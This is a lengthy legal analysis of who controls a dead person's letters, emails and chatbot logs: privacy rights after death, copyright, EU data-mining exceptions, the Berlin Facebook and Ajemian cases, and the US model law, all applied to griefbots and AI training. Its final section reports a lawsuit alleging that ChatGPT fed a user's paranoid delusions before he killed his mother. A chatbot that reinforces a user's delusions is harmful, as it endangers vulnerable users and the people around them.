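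Relatives bring the most successful claims. They sue over injuries to their own privacy, usually caused by pictures. Vanessa Bryant recovered about $30 million over photographs of the crash that killed her daughter and her husband, the basketball player Kobe Bryant. In 2010 a California court let parents sue the highway patrol for circulating pictures of their daughter's body after a car accident. The court also said that families have no privacy right in descriptions of a relative's death. A federal appeals court had already rejected a mother's claim over a "lurid" written account of her daughter's murder.

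Judges treat descriptions and photographs differently partly to protect free speech, since the public is more likely to learn something it needs to know from a description. A family may therefore have a stronger claim over one photograph than over a thousand pages of private letters. Claims over photographs can also fail, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court dismissed one because the parents did not appear in the photograph.

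Relatives do even worse when they complain that someone has misrepresented the dead. The daughters of a ship's captain who died at sea sued over his portrayal in the film *The Perfect Storm*. The court suggested that close family could sue over an egregious falsehood but did not find this one egregious enough. A son who sued over opinions that a griefbot invented for his father would probably face the same obstacle.

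Federal health privacy rules are a clearer exception. They protect a patient's records for 50 years after death, and the personal representative can exercise the patient's rights during that time. However, they apply only to hospitals, doctors, insurers and the businesses that work for them, so they don't protect a diagnosis mentioned in a letter to a sister, even if the hospital's record of it is protected.

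The largest exception protects commercial value. After Elvis Presley died in 1977, many disputes arose over who could profit from his identity, and in the following decades many states let heirs inherit rights in a dead person's name, likeness or voice. The rights last from ten years to forever, depending on the state, and some states grant them only to people whose identity had a market value. Allen and Rothman think these laws have the wrong priorities because they encourage companies to profit from dead celebrities and give ordinary families little power to stop commercial use of their dead relatives' identities. They would protect everyone, but limit how long the protection lasts and leave room for free speech.

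### China, Singapore and South Africa

China gives relatives broader statutory rights than most Western countries do. Its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets close relatives consult, copy, correct and delete a dead person's information for their own lawful and legitimate interests, unless that person arranged otherwise. China's Civil Code also lets a spouse, children or parents sue someone who violates a dead person's privacy, reputation or likeness. If there are none, other close relatives can sue.

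South Africa's main privacy law protects only the living, according to ITLawCo's *DSARs for deceased data subjects*. Singapore's rules on security and disclosure also cover people who died within the last ten years, but its rules on collection and use do not. A Singaporean company could therefore train an internal model on a dead customer's emails more easily than it could show those emails to the public through a search tool. Archivists who worry about irreversible uses would object more to the training than to the search tool.

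| Jurisdiction | What survives death | Who can act | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Instructions left in life; otherwise limited data rights | Person named in the instructions, or heirs | No fixed term |
| Italy | GDPR rights, including deletion and objection | Anyone with an interest of their own, an agent, or relatives with good reason | No fixed term |
| Spain | Access, correction and deletion | Relatives, heirs, or people and institutions the dead person named | No fixed term |
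| Denmark | The whole GDPR | The statute names nobody | 10 years |
| Estonia | Consent and data protection principles | Successors | 10 years, or 20 for minors |
| Hungary | Most GDPR rights with an authorisation, fewer without | Authorised person or close relative | 5 years |
| Germany | Dignity | Close relatives, or someone the dead person named | Until memory fades |
| UK | Possibly confidence | Personal representative | Unsettled |
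| US | Health records | Personal representative | 50 years |
| US, in many states | Commercial use of name, likeness or voice | Usually heirs | 10 years to forever |
| China | Data rights, privacy, reputation and likeness | Close relatives | No fixed term |
| Singapore | Security and limits on disclosure | Personal representative or nearest relative | 10 years |
| South Africa | Nothing under the main privacy law | Nobody | None |

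Most of these systems rely on relatives, so they protect best against companies. They protect less well against relatives who want to use the letters themselves, unless the writer left written instructions.

### The living people in the letters

A dead woman's email to a living friend is also information about the friend, so privacy law can protect it indirectly. European regulators described this protection in a 2007 opinion that CNIL summarises. Their example is haemophilia, which runs in families, so a dead parent's diagnosis can reveal a living son's. They added that an organisation may have to protect a dead person's data if it doesn't know the person has died. A developer with a hundred million emails will seldom know which of the writers have died.

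*Dead Ringers?* calls the case for some indirect protection overwhelming but warns against stretching it. If a story about a dead man's temper counted as personal data about each of his grandchildren, so would almost any family history, and the concept of personal data would stop being useful for the living too. A letter is much more closely connected to a living person when it names them or describes their health.

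Where the GDPR covers information in a letter about a living person, a developer needs a legal ground to use it. Companies that train AI usually rely on "legitimate interests". They must weigh these against the interests of the people concerned and consider what those people could reasonably expect. Someone who wrote to a friend in 2005 could hardly have expected a company to train a chatbot on the reply. Information about health, religion, politics or sex life, which private letters often contain, needs a further justification.

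Living people can object to the use of their data and often have it deleted. These rights work well against retrieval, but for training they are far more useful before the model is trained than after, and few people will know in time to object. A company that gets data from someone else must normally inform the people in it, but the GDPR makes an exception where this would take disproportionate effort, and tracing everyone in millions of old emails could well qualify. Archives and researchers can also refuse a deletion that would seriously impair their work.

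The GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activities, so a widower can search his wife's letters with a program on his own computer without having to consider her friends' data rights. If he uploads the letters to a griefbot company, the regulation applies to the company, which then holds information about people who never signed up for its service.

### Does a trained model contain personal data?

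These rights apply to a trained model only if the model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models do not contain personal data, because they store word fragments and the mathematical relations between them. On this view, a living correspondent has rights over the company's training files and what the chatbot writes, but not over the model's weights.

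In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different position in an opinion that the Irish authority had requested. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract training data about individuals or that users would get such data through their questions, even by accident. Regulators should consider all the methods people are reasonably likely to use to get the data.

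The Board's approach fits the extraction experiments better, because researchers recovered personal details from models that store only weights. A griefbot fine-tuned on 3,000 messages would very probably fail the Board's test, and a general-purpose model could fail too if it has memorised some people's details.

The Board said that if a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order the developer to delete the data or even the model. Such an order is realistic for a griefbot but hardly for a model with a billion users, so most complaints will probably end with filters on what the model writes.

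In most EU countries, all of this stops mattering for a letter once everyone in it has died.

### Laws on digital replicas

Newer laws aimed at AI imitations do little to protect letters, because they mostly concern how a person looks and sounds. The EU AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. This definition could cover an AI-generated video of a dead man reading his own letters aloud, but not a chatbot that writes in his style. Under a separate rule, providers must make sure that users know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. That rule applies to text griefbots, but it does not restrict whose messages a company uses to make them.

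The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary may show that a model was trained on a large email collection, but it won't show whether a particular letter was included.

Several US states have extended their publicity laws to AI. In 2024 California made it unlawful to use a digital replica of a dead personality's voice or likeness in films, recordings and similar works without permission from the rights holders, for 70 years after death. The minimum award is $10,000. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of the same year protects everyone's voice, name and likeness, including against AI imitations. Its protection lasts at least ten years after death and continues as long as the heirs keep using the rights commercially. Neither statute gives heirs control over the wording of private messages. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill from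 2024, likewise concerned voices and visual likenesses.

A company that sold a text-only griefbot under a dead person's real name might break some states' publicity laws, but only because it used the name, so it could avoid the problem by giving the bot a generic name such as "Grandma".

Chinese rules come somewhat closer to covering messages. Since January 2023, companies offering tools that edit faces or voices have had to tell users to get separate consent from the person whose face or voice is edited. In April 2026, China's internet regulator published draft rules on digital humans, which would require clear labels and consent for using someone's personal information to create one. That information could include messages. But because the draft rules are aimed at digital humans, they would probably not affect a developer who added the same messages to a general training dataset.

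### Ruth's emails in three countries

In the earlier example, Ruth told her sister Clara in confidence that their brother Tom was drinking again. Suppose she wrote this by email and died in 2020. In 2026 an AI company buys her mailbox, trains a public chatbot on it and lets anyone search it. Clara, Tom and Ruth's son all object.

In Italy, the son can use Ruth's GDPR rights if he has an interest of his own or family reasons that deserve protection, unless she forbade it in writing. He can ask what the company holds, object to its use and demand deletion. Tom can act for himself. His position is probably stronger, because a drinking problem is health information and the company would struggle to justify using it. Clara has rights over what the emails reveal about her. The company would have to take the emails out of the search tool. It would also have to do something about the chatbot if a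 regulator found personal data in the model.

In the UK, Tom and Clara have much the same rights, but the son has none under data protection law. If he is Ruth's personal representative, he could try to enforce a duty of confidence, though it is uncertain whether he would succeed. An email in which Ruth described only her own debts would therefore have much less protection in London than in Rome.

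In most of the United States, the son has no privacy claim. Tom could sue if the search tool exposed his drinking to the public and a court found the disclosure highly offensive and of no legitimate public concern. He would have little basis for a claim over training that never revealed it. California's consumer privacy law lets residents make larger businesses delete information collected from them, but the information about Tom came from Ruth. If the company gave the chatbot Ruth's voice, her son might have a claim under a state publicity law. In California, this would require that her name, voice or likeness had commercial value when she died or because of her death.

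## Who holds the copyright in a dead person's letters?

Even if Ruth's son has no privacy claim over her emails, he probably owns the copyright in them as her heir, which gives him decades of control over who may copy their wording.

### The paper and the words

In 1741, the London bookseller Edmund Curll published letters that the poet Alexander Pope had exchanged with Jonathan Swift and other friends. When Pope sued, Curll argued that a letter is a gift, so Pope no longer owned anything in the letters he had sent. Lord Chancellor Hardwicke answered that the recipient might own the paper the letters were written on, but this "does not give a licence to any person whatsoever to publish them" (quoted in Deazley, *Commentary on Pope v. Curl (1741)*, 2008). Pope could therefore block publication of the letters he had written, but not of those he had received. According to the University of Bristol's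 *A Very Bookish Feud* (2026), the idea that someone could own a text separately from the object it was written on was new at the time.

The rule soon helped a dead writer's estate. In 1774, Lord Chesterfield's executors sued his son's widow to stop her from printing Chesterfield's letters to his son, as the judge recounted in *Wetmore v. Scovell*, an 1842 New York case. The executors won, even though the widow had the letters. The court encouraged the executors to allow publication if they saw no harm in it, and the book came out the same year.

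American judges at first disagreed about whether to protect ordinary letters. In *Wetmore v. Scovell*, the judge refused to stop the publication of private letters that had no literary value. Another New York court rejected the literary-value requirement in *Woolsey v. Judd* (1855), holding that writers keep an exclusive right in their letters even after sending them. Today a message needs only a little originality to qualify for copyright. A page of family news easily has enough, but a text such as "Running late, see you at eight" probably does not. In a chatbot log, US copyright may cover what the dead person typed, but not replies that the software generated on its own.

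### Why an archive often cannot license its letters

People mostly keep letters from others, so the copyright in a collection of papers is usually spread among many writers and their heirs. Princeton could let readers see T. S. Eliot's letters to Emily Hale, but only Eliot's estate could publish them.

An archive that wanted to license a whole collection to an AI company might have to trace the heirs of every correspondent. The Society of American Archivists' *Rights in the Digital Era* describes how the University of California, Los Angeles, had trouble with just four photograph collections that lacked a transfer of copyright. Staff found heirs for two collections and got their permission, but couldn't get permission for the other two. The library posted those anyway, with a disclaimer, because it thought a lawsuit was very unlikely. That was a reasonable risk for a website, since the library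 could take the pictures down if an heir objected, but the low chance of a lawsuit would be a much worse basis for allowing AI training.

Finding one heir may not settle the matter either. In the United States, each co-owner of a copyright can normally grant a nonexclusive licence without asking the others, as long as they share the proceeds. If a brother and sister inherit the copyright in their mother's letters, he could license them for AI training over her objection. In the UK, all co-owners have to agree.

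### When copyright ends

In the EU, the UK and the United States, copyright normally lasts for the writer's life plus 70 years, and runs to the end of the calendar year. If a woman died in 1960, her letters leave copyright on January 1, 2031, whether she wrote them in 1910 or 1959.

Old unpublished letters have special rules. In the United States, letters unpublished before 1978 stayed in copyright at least until the end of 2002, however long ago the writer had died. If the copyright owner published them between 1978 and 2002, protection lasts at least until the end of 2047. In the UK, if the writer died before 1969 and the letters were unpublished on August 1, 1989, copyright lasts until the end of 2039. A British merchant's unpublished letters from 1790 are therefore still in copyright, though almost nobody could say who owns the copyright.

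| Letter | Country | Last day of copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Writer died in 1960, never published | US | December 31, 2030 |
| Writer died in 1960, never published | UK | December 31, 2039 |
| Writer died in 1900, never published | US | December 31, 2002 |
| Writer died in 1900, first published in 1995 | US | December 31, 2047 |
| Writer died in 1900, never published | UK | December 31, 2039 |
| Email written for an employer in 2001, never published | US | December 31, 2121 |

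The last date comes from a US rule under which copyright in unpublished work made for an employer lasts 120 years from the work's creation. The rule makes it even harder to defend the claim that emails in collections like Enron's are in the public domain.

France also gives authors a separate right to decide whether a work is made public. After an author's death, this right passes first to any executors the author named for the purpose, then to the children, and then to the spouse, unless the author decided otherwise. It can outlast the copyright. If the heirs clearly abuse it, for instance by suppressing important letters for no good reason, a court can step in. A search tool that showed unpublished letters to the public would probably need the heirs' approval. It is harder to argue that training a model on the letters makes them public if the model never reveals them.

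### How letters shaped fair use

Fair use is the US defence that lets people copy protected work without permission in some circumstances, and AI developers rely on it. *Commentary on Folsom v. Marsh (1841)* (Bracha, 2008) traces the defence's foundations to a dispute over George Washington's letters. The historian Jared Sparks had published a large edition of the letters. Charles Upham, a clergyman, then wrote a two-volume life of Washington, taking 353 of its 866 pages from that edition.

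Upham's publishers argued that letters like these could not be in copyright. Justice Joseph Story disagreed. The Circuit Court in Massachusetts, in *Folsom et al. v. Marsh et al* (1841), held that writers have an exclusive copyright in letters of every kind, including business and private ones. To decide whether Upham's copying was acceptable, Story considered the purpose of the selections, how much he had taken and how valuable it was, and whether the new book would hurt sales of the old one. Congress put a version of this test into the Copyright Act of 1976. Courts now weigh four factors:

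1. the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it adds something new;
2. the nature of the work;
3. how much of the work someone copied;
4. the effect on the work's market or value.

Whether a work is unpublished matters mainly to the second fair use factor. In 1985, the US Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had printed extracts from former president Gerald Ford's memoirs before the book came out. BYU's *Unpublished Works* quotes the Court's view that authors may choose whether, when, where and in what form to publish.

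Two years later, the novelist J. D. Salinger used this principle against a biographer, Ian Hamilton. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Salinger v. Random House, Inc*, Hamilton had found Salinger's letters in university libraries, which had received them from the recipients. When Salinger objected, Hamilton replaced most of the quotations with paraphrases. Judge Newman (1987), in *Salinger v. Random House, Inc*, decided that many of the paraphrases were still too close to the original. Material from the letters appeared on at least 40% of the book's pages. Hamilton could report the facts in the letters, but he could not copy Salinger's way of expressing them.

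Publishers feared that the decision would make it impossible to quote unpublished letters. They worried more in 1989, when the same appeals court considered a critical biography of L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, who had died in 1986. A company with rights from the estate objected to quotations from Hubbard's letters and diaries. The judges rejected most of the fair use defence, and let the book stay on sale only because the company had waited too long to sue. The court was more lenient in 1991, when it ruled against the widow of the novelist Richard Wright over short passages that Margaret Walker had used from letters he had sent her.

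In 1992, Congress amended the statute so that a work's unpublished status does not by itself rule out fair use. Courts must still weigh all four factors, and the fact that a letter is unpublished still counts against whoever copies it.

### What the AI rulings leave open

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether training language models on published books was fair use. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair use because its purpose was very different from the books' own, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had produced too little evidence of harm to their sales. Chhabria thought training without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing books.

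Neither judge had to rule on unpublished work, and their reasoning is hard to apply to letters. An ordinary family's letters have no sales to lose, which helps the developer, but the writer never offered them to the public, which helps the heirs. It is also unclear how much the source of the letters would matter. Alsup approved of scanning books that Anthropic had bought, but someone who buys a letter at auction gets a work that its author never put on sale.

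Both decisions also depended on what the models output. The writers suing Anthropic did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books, and tests on Meta's model produced no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books in the Meta case. A griefbot fine-tuned on one person's 3,000 messages could easily reproduce more of its training text.

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training, and it sided with the copyright owner. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. ROSS's contractors used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law, to write training questions. The court held that this was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, noted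 that ROSS's system was not generative, because it only returned passages from existing court opinions.

*First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) lists further differences between the ROSS case and the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: headnotes are less creative than most books, and ROSS competed more directly with the work it had copied. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect other courts to test the reasoning soon.

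Several parts of that reasoning could help a letter writer's heirs. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the second factor slightly favored ROSS because the headnotes were published and mostly factual. Unpublished letters would not meet the first condition. ROSS also pointed out that it had copied less than 0.1% of Westlaw's headnotes, but the court treated each headnote as a complete work. A court could likewise treat each letter in a collection of a million as a complete work. The court also did not accept convenience as a justification for copying, when ROSS could have written its questions from public court opinions instead.

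The fourth factor could also change as companies buy more private messages. Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit* (2026) includes harm to potential markets among the court's reasons. Google's purchase of Spirit Airlines' data shows a market for such messages exists, so heirs could argue that unlicensed training costs them a fee. The California judges rejected a similar argument about books, because any copying looks harmful if courts assume the owner was entitled to be paid for it.

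Retrieval raises a more familiar copyright issue, because users see the letter's words. ROSS's tool showed users only court opinions, which nobody owns, so Google Books is a closer comparison. In 2015, another appeals court allowed Google to scan whole books and show short extracts in search results, partly because the extracts did not replace the books. An archive has a good argument for fair use if its search tool shows two lines and a box number, but not if it prints whole letters. Under the *Salinger* decision, a close paraphrase could infringe too, though a short factual summary should be safe.

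### Text and data mining in the EU

The EU has no general fair use defence, but a 2019 directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. One lets research organisations, libraries and archives copy works to mine them for scientific research if they have lawful access, and contracts cannot take this right away. The other lets anyone with lawful access, including companies, copy works for mining unless the copyright owner has expressly reserved the right. For online material, the owner must do this in a form that software can read.

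Most lawyers accept that the second exception can cover AI training. The exception suits publishers, who know what they own, much better than families. An heir in Lyon may not know that a library in Vienna has put her grandfather's letters online, and so will not reserve her rights. The library can block crawlers, but if it does not hold the copyright, whether that counts as a reservation is uncertain. A company would have no lawful access to letters in a closed box, so the exception would not cover them.

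In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of memorised song lyrics, and that the copyright exceptions for text and data mining did not cover those copies. Heirs could use the same argument against a model that had memorised a letter. The exceptions cover only the copying needed for analysis, so they don't let a retrieval system show letters to the public. EU rules on quotation won't help such a system much, because they apply only to works already lawfully made available to the public.

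### Copyright as a substitute for privacy

People have long used copyright to keep letters private. In an influential 1890 article, the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued that judges in earlier cases about letters had been protecting privacy but calling it property. They wanted the law to recognise a separate right to privacy. Where that right ends at death, copyright is often the only legal claim left.

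In 2021, the Duchess of Sussex won privacy and copyright claims in Britain against a newspaper that had published much of a letter she wrote to her father. If a newspaper did the same after her death, the privacy claim would be gone, but her heirs could sue over the copyright until 70 years after she died.

An heir can ask a court to stop the copying, but in the United States winning money is harder. If the family had not registered the letters before the copying began, they can recover only their actual losses and the infringer's profits from the letters. For one family's letters in a training set of trillions of words, that would be close to nothing. Registering the letters can also make them less private. Salinger registered his before suing, which meant leaving copies at the Copyright Office, where the public could ask to see them.

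Even a successful claim protects only the wording. If Ruth's email reports that Tom is drinking again, her son can object to a chatbot that repeats her sentences, but not to one that tells people about Tom's drinking. The recipient also has some freedom to use the letters. *Lord And Lady Perceval v Phipps*, an English case of 1813, let a defendant use private letters to disprove false allegations.

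Copyright also lets whoever inherits it decide how the letters are used, and that person may not share the writer's wishes. Stephen Joyce, James Joyce's grandson, was known for refusing scholars permission to quote, partly to protect the family's privacy. Another heir could sell the same kind of letters to an AI company, and the writer's request for secrecy would not by itself make that an infringement. Writers can leave the copyright to a friend, library or anyone else they trust, even if someone else inherits their other property.

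Tom has no copyright in Ruth's email because he didn't write it, and Clara owns the copyright only in her replies. Copyright in Ruth's email lasts until 70 years after her death, however long Tom and Clara live. If a woman who died in 1960 had written about a baby born in 1958, her letter would leave copyright when the child was 72.

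## Who can open a dead person's accounts and chatbot logs?

An heir can own the copyright in a dead woman's emails and still be unable to read them, if the only copies are in an account the heir can't open. A relative who gets into the account can search the messages with AI or give them to a griefbot company. The company that runs the service has the messages either way, and can keep using them as far as its terms and the law allow.

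### The Berlin Facebook case

In January 2011, a 14-year-old girl in Berlin joined Facebook with her parents' permission. On December 3, 2012, an underground train hit and killed her. Her parents wanted to know whether she had been thinking of suicide, and they also had to answer the train driver's claim for damages. According to the final judgment, BGH's *Digitaler Nachlass* (2018), her mother tried to log in with the girl's details but couldn't, because Facebook had turned the account into a memorial page on December 9 after someone reported the death. The girl's friends could still see what she had shared with them, but nobody outside Facebook could open her private messages, even with the right password.

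A regional court in Berlin ruled for the mother in 2015, but the city's appeal court reversed the ruling in May 2017. The appeal judges did not decide whether the parents could inherit the account, because they thought the secrecy of telecommunications barred access either way. German law did not let a provider pass messages to anyone outside the exchange unless a statute on telecommunications expressly allowed it, and the inheritance rules do not mention telecommunications. Both sides of each conversation would have had to consent. Even if the girl had agreed, her friends had not, and Facebook's memorial policy gave them reason to expect that nobody would read what they had written to her.

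The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) sided with the parents on July 12, 2018. In Germany, heirs take over a dead person's contracts along with everything else, so the parents had replaced their daughter as Facebook's customer and could demand the access she had been entitled to. Facebook's memorial rules did not prevent this, because they appeared only on its help pages and were not part of the contract. Even if they had been, the court would have struck them down because, as Global Legal Monitor's *Germany* (2018) explains, they let heirs inherit the contract but took away the access that was its purpose.

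### Why messages pass to heirs like letters

The court compared the messages to private papers. Nobody disputes that letters and diaries pass to the heirs, however intimate they are, and two rules of German inheritance law would make no sense if private papers did not. When several heirs divide an estate, documents about the dead person's private life stay in common ownership. Someone who sells an inheritance normally keeps the family papers and pictures.

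The judges saw no reason to treat a message differently because it was on a server. If the girl had printed her messages or saved them on a USB stick, her parents would have inherited them with the rest of her belongings. Her friends would have had just as much interest in secrecy in that case, so their protection should not depend on where she kept the messages.

Some legal scholars had proposed that heirs get only the messages about money and property. The court rejected this because someone would have to read every message to sort them, and it was unclear who could lawfully do that.

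The court reasoned that the daughter's friends, like people who send a letter, could not control who read their messages after they arrived. They had to expect that she might show the messages to someone, or die and leave them to heirs. Facebook had promised to deliver messages to an account, without checking who was using it. The parents also did not count as outsiders under the secrecy rule, because they had taken their daughter's place in the exchange. German legislation now states that telecommunications secrecy does not stop heirs from exercising a user's rights, according to DATUREX's *Rights of the Heir of the End User and Other Authorised Persons*, an unofficial translation.

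The comparison with paper holds for where messages are kept, but less well for how many there are, because people throw most of their notes away, while Facebook keeps messages until someone deletes them. Many of the friends were probably about 15 too. The court accepted that children's data need more protection, but thought that young users also know a recipient can pass a message on. They do, but a girl who confides in a friend has not chosen to tell the friend's parents.

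The ruling also gave little weight to what the daughter might have wanted. The court held that the protection of her personality after death did not stop even her most private messages from passing to her heirs, and did not give relatives who were not heirs priority over the heirs in claiming them.

When the court weighed the friends' data protection rights against the parents' interests, it stressed how narrow the purpose was. Two people, the girl's closest relatives, would read messages that already existed. Facebook would not use the messages for advertising or to build a personality profile, and they would not reach a large group of strangers. A griefbot made from the same messages comes close to a personality profile, and having a company build it would give the friends' words to another business. The court's reasoning therefore supports parents reading the messages, or searching them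 on their own computer, much more strongly than it supports having a company train a model on them.

### A PDF of 14,000 pages

In August 2018, Facebook sent the mother a USB stick with a single PDF of more than 14,000 pages. She complained that it was unstructured and that the search function worked only with English terms. Facebook said it had sorted the material by category and date. The regional court imposed a €10,000 penalty, the appeal court lifted it, and the Federal Court of Justice restored it, as BGH's *Auslegung eines Vollstreckungstitels über den Zugang der Erben zum Benutzerkonto* (2020) records. The Federal Court ruled, almost eight years after the daughter's death, that her parents had to be able to move around the account as she had, but without actively using it.

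A family with today's AI tools might find the PDF more useful than the account, because a retrieval program could search it. The parents would still have to judge whether a joke about dying had been serious. The file would also be a convenient starting point for training a griefbot. Once a company hands over such a copy, it can't practically control what the heirs do with it.

The 2018 commentary *Zugang für die Erben gesichert, aber viele Fragen offen*, on the legal site Verfassungsblog, welcomed the end of platforms' sole control over such accounts but found the court's handling of the legal questions rather rough. The judges expressly left open, for example, whether a company could exclude inheritance in its standard terms.

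German heirs could probably use the same reasoning to get a dead user's chatbot logs. The user has a contract with the chatbot company, and a log is much like a diary, which heirs also inherit. Their case might be easier, because no friend wrote the other half of the conversation. But people the user wrote about would have no more protection than people mentioned in a diary, and the logs may contain things the user wanted no friend or relative to hear.

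### The Ajemian case in Massachusetts

John Ajemian died in a bicycle accident in August 2006, aged 43, without a will. He had used a Yahoo email account for four years. According to Bowditch's *Massachusetts Highest Court Rules in Favor of Personal Representatives' Access* (2017), his brother and sister wanted to get into the account so they could contact his friends about his death. His brother Robert said he had set up the account and once knew the password, but had forgotten it.

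Yahoo relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law that generally stops email providers from disclosing the contents of customers' messages. Robert and Marianne Ajemian, whom a court had appointed as their brother John's personal representatives, argued that two exceptions covered them. In *Marianne Ajemian, coadministrator, & another vs. Yahoo!, Inc* (Lenk, 2017), the state's highest court held that the first exception, for a user's agents, did not apply, because an agent acts under the control of the person represented, while the siblings answered to a court. The second exception lets a provider disclose messages with the user's "lawful consent". Yahoo argued that only a living user could give this consent, but the court held that the siblings could give it on John's behalf.

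The siblings still did not get the emails, because the court decided only that federal law permitted Yahoo to release them, not that Yahoo had to. Yahoo also claimed that its terms of service let it refuse access and even delete the messages, and the judges sent that dispute back to the lower court. *Estate Planning — Digital Inheritance* (2018) reports that the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, more than eleven years after John's death.

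The German parents could force Facebook to open the account because they had inherited a contract, whereas the American siblings could only give consent, which does little if the company does not want to cooperate. People who had corresponded with the dead fared badly in both countries. Under the American statute, consent from either the sender or a recipient is enough for disclosure, so John's friends had no say over the emails they had sent him.

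### The American model law, step by step

Most US states have adopted some version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a model law from 2015. A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to manage another person's affairs, such as an executor. The model law settles who gets a dead user's data in this order:

1. If the user made a choice in the company's own digital-legacy tool, the company follows it. The choice overrides the will, as long as the user could have changed it at any time.
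2. If the user made no such choice, instructions in a will or another written record count. They override the company's standard terms.
3. If the user left no instructions at all, the terms of service decide.
4. If the terms do not deal with the matter, the executor gets a list of the user's messages and most other files, but needs a court order for what the messages say.

Suppose a man used Google's tool in 2018 to share his Gmail with his wife. They divorced, and in 2026 he made a will that left his emails to his daughter. If he dies without changing the setting, his former wife gets the emails despite the will. Companies can apply this rule easily because they can check their own records without interpreting a will. The risk is that users may forget which setting they chose.

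Even an executor with clear instructions may have to wait. The company can ask for a court order, charge a fee, and decide whether to open the account or just send a copy of its contents.

The model law also bars fiduciaries and people named in a digital-legacy tool from using their authority to impersonate the user. Its drafters were probably thinking of someone who sends emails in a dead person's name, not of griefbots. But an executor who obtained a woman's emails and had a company build a bot that wrote as her would risk breaking this rule, especially if the bot contacted people who had known her.

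### The list of messages and their contents

The model law treats the list of messages, which it calls a catalogue, very differently from their contents. The catalogue shows whom the user exchanged messages with, at which addresses, and when. Yahoo had given the Ajemians this kind of information after they got a court order. They could have used it to write to John's friends, but by 2009 they were suing for the messages themselves, as property of the estate.

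The distinction between the catalogue of messages and their text protects dead users less than it may seem to. A list showing sixty emails to a cancer clinic, or messages to a colleague at two in the morning every night for a year, reveals a good deal by itself. Still, nobody can train a convincing griefbot on addresses and dates, and an executor who has only the catalogue cannot give an AI company the correspondents' words.

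John Ajemian died at 43 and left neither a will nor instructions about his email. If the model law had applied, his siblings would have been entitled to the list at most, unless a court ordered more. The Massachusetts judges let his representatives consent for him, whereas under the model law the first question is whether he consented himself. The model law better protects people who wanted secrecy, but it also blocks the families of people who would gladly have shared their messages but never thought about it.

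### What the platforms' tools release

A choice made in a digital-legacy tool takes priority, so the design of these tools matters a great deal. Van Kempen and colleagues summarised the large platforms' procedures, mostly from help pages dated 2024. Google's Inactive Account Manager starts when a user has been inactive for a chosen period of three to 18 months, so nobody has to prove a death. Apple asks for a death certificate and an access key the user created in advance.

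| Company | Whom a user can name | What that person gets | Private messages | If the user chose nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Up to ten people | Data the user selected | Yes, if the user included Gmail | Close relatives or a representative can ask for data or closure |
| Apple | Up to five people | Most iCloud data, but no saved passwords or payment details | Yes, if stored in iCloud | Heirs generally need a court order |
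| Meta (Facebook) | One person | Control of the memorial page, and a copy of shared posts if the user allowed it | No | Facebook makes a memorial page once it learns of the death |
| Microsoft | Nobody | Nothing | Only with a court order or subpoena | The same |

A Facebook user's legacy contact therefore cannot read the user's messages. For many people that is probably the right result. But the Berlin parents would have learned nothing more as their daughter's legacy contacts, because what they needed was in her messages. X, formerly Twitter, will deactivate a dead user's account at the family's request, but it does not give anyone the contents.

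These tools mostly let people choose who gets their data, rather than what the recipient may do with it. A woman who shares her Gmail with her son so he can find the insurance papers has also given him enough to have a griefbot made. Her choices also don't determine what the platform may do with its own copy.

### OpenAI and the killing of Suzanne Adams

AI companies have done less than the older platforms to prepare for their users' deaths. In December 2025, Ars Technica reported that OpenAI had no policy on dead users' data. The issue arose after Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams of Greenwich, Connecticut, and then himself in August 2025. Her heirs sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft over his conversations with ChatGPT, which they say fed his paranoid delusions (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid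 delusions’*). Soelberg had posted videos of some of the conversations online, but the heirs said OpenAI would not give them the full history.

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had relied on a complete chat history to defend itself in another lawsuit, brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself. OpenAI argued that a "full reading of his chat history" showed ChatGPT had not caused his death, and that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

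The two cases differ, since Raine's parents had found many of his chats themselves, while Adams's heirs wanted the logs of the man who killed her. But a company that holds the only complete copy of a log has a clear advantage over a family with only fragments, because only the company can check the other side's claims against the full log.

Inheritance rules would not help Adams's heirs much, because a right to open Soelberg's account would belong to his estate, not his victim's. Her heirs can instead ask the court to order OpenAI to produce the logs as evidence. In the copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, for example, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Some of the people who wrote them had very probably died and so could not object.

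The model law offers little certainty to an ordinary family without a lawsuit. The personal website veda.ng applies the law's steps to ChatGPT. The first step does not apply because OpenAI has no tool for naming an heir. A will that lets an executor read the dead person's Gmail does not automatically cover chatbot logs. That leaves the terms of service, which state that users own what they type but include no procedure for a widow to get a copy.

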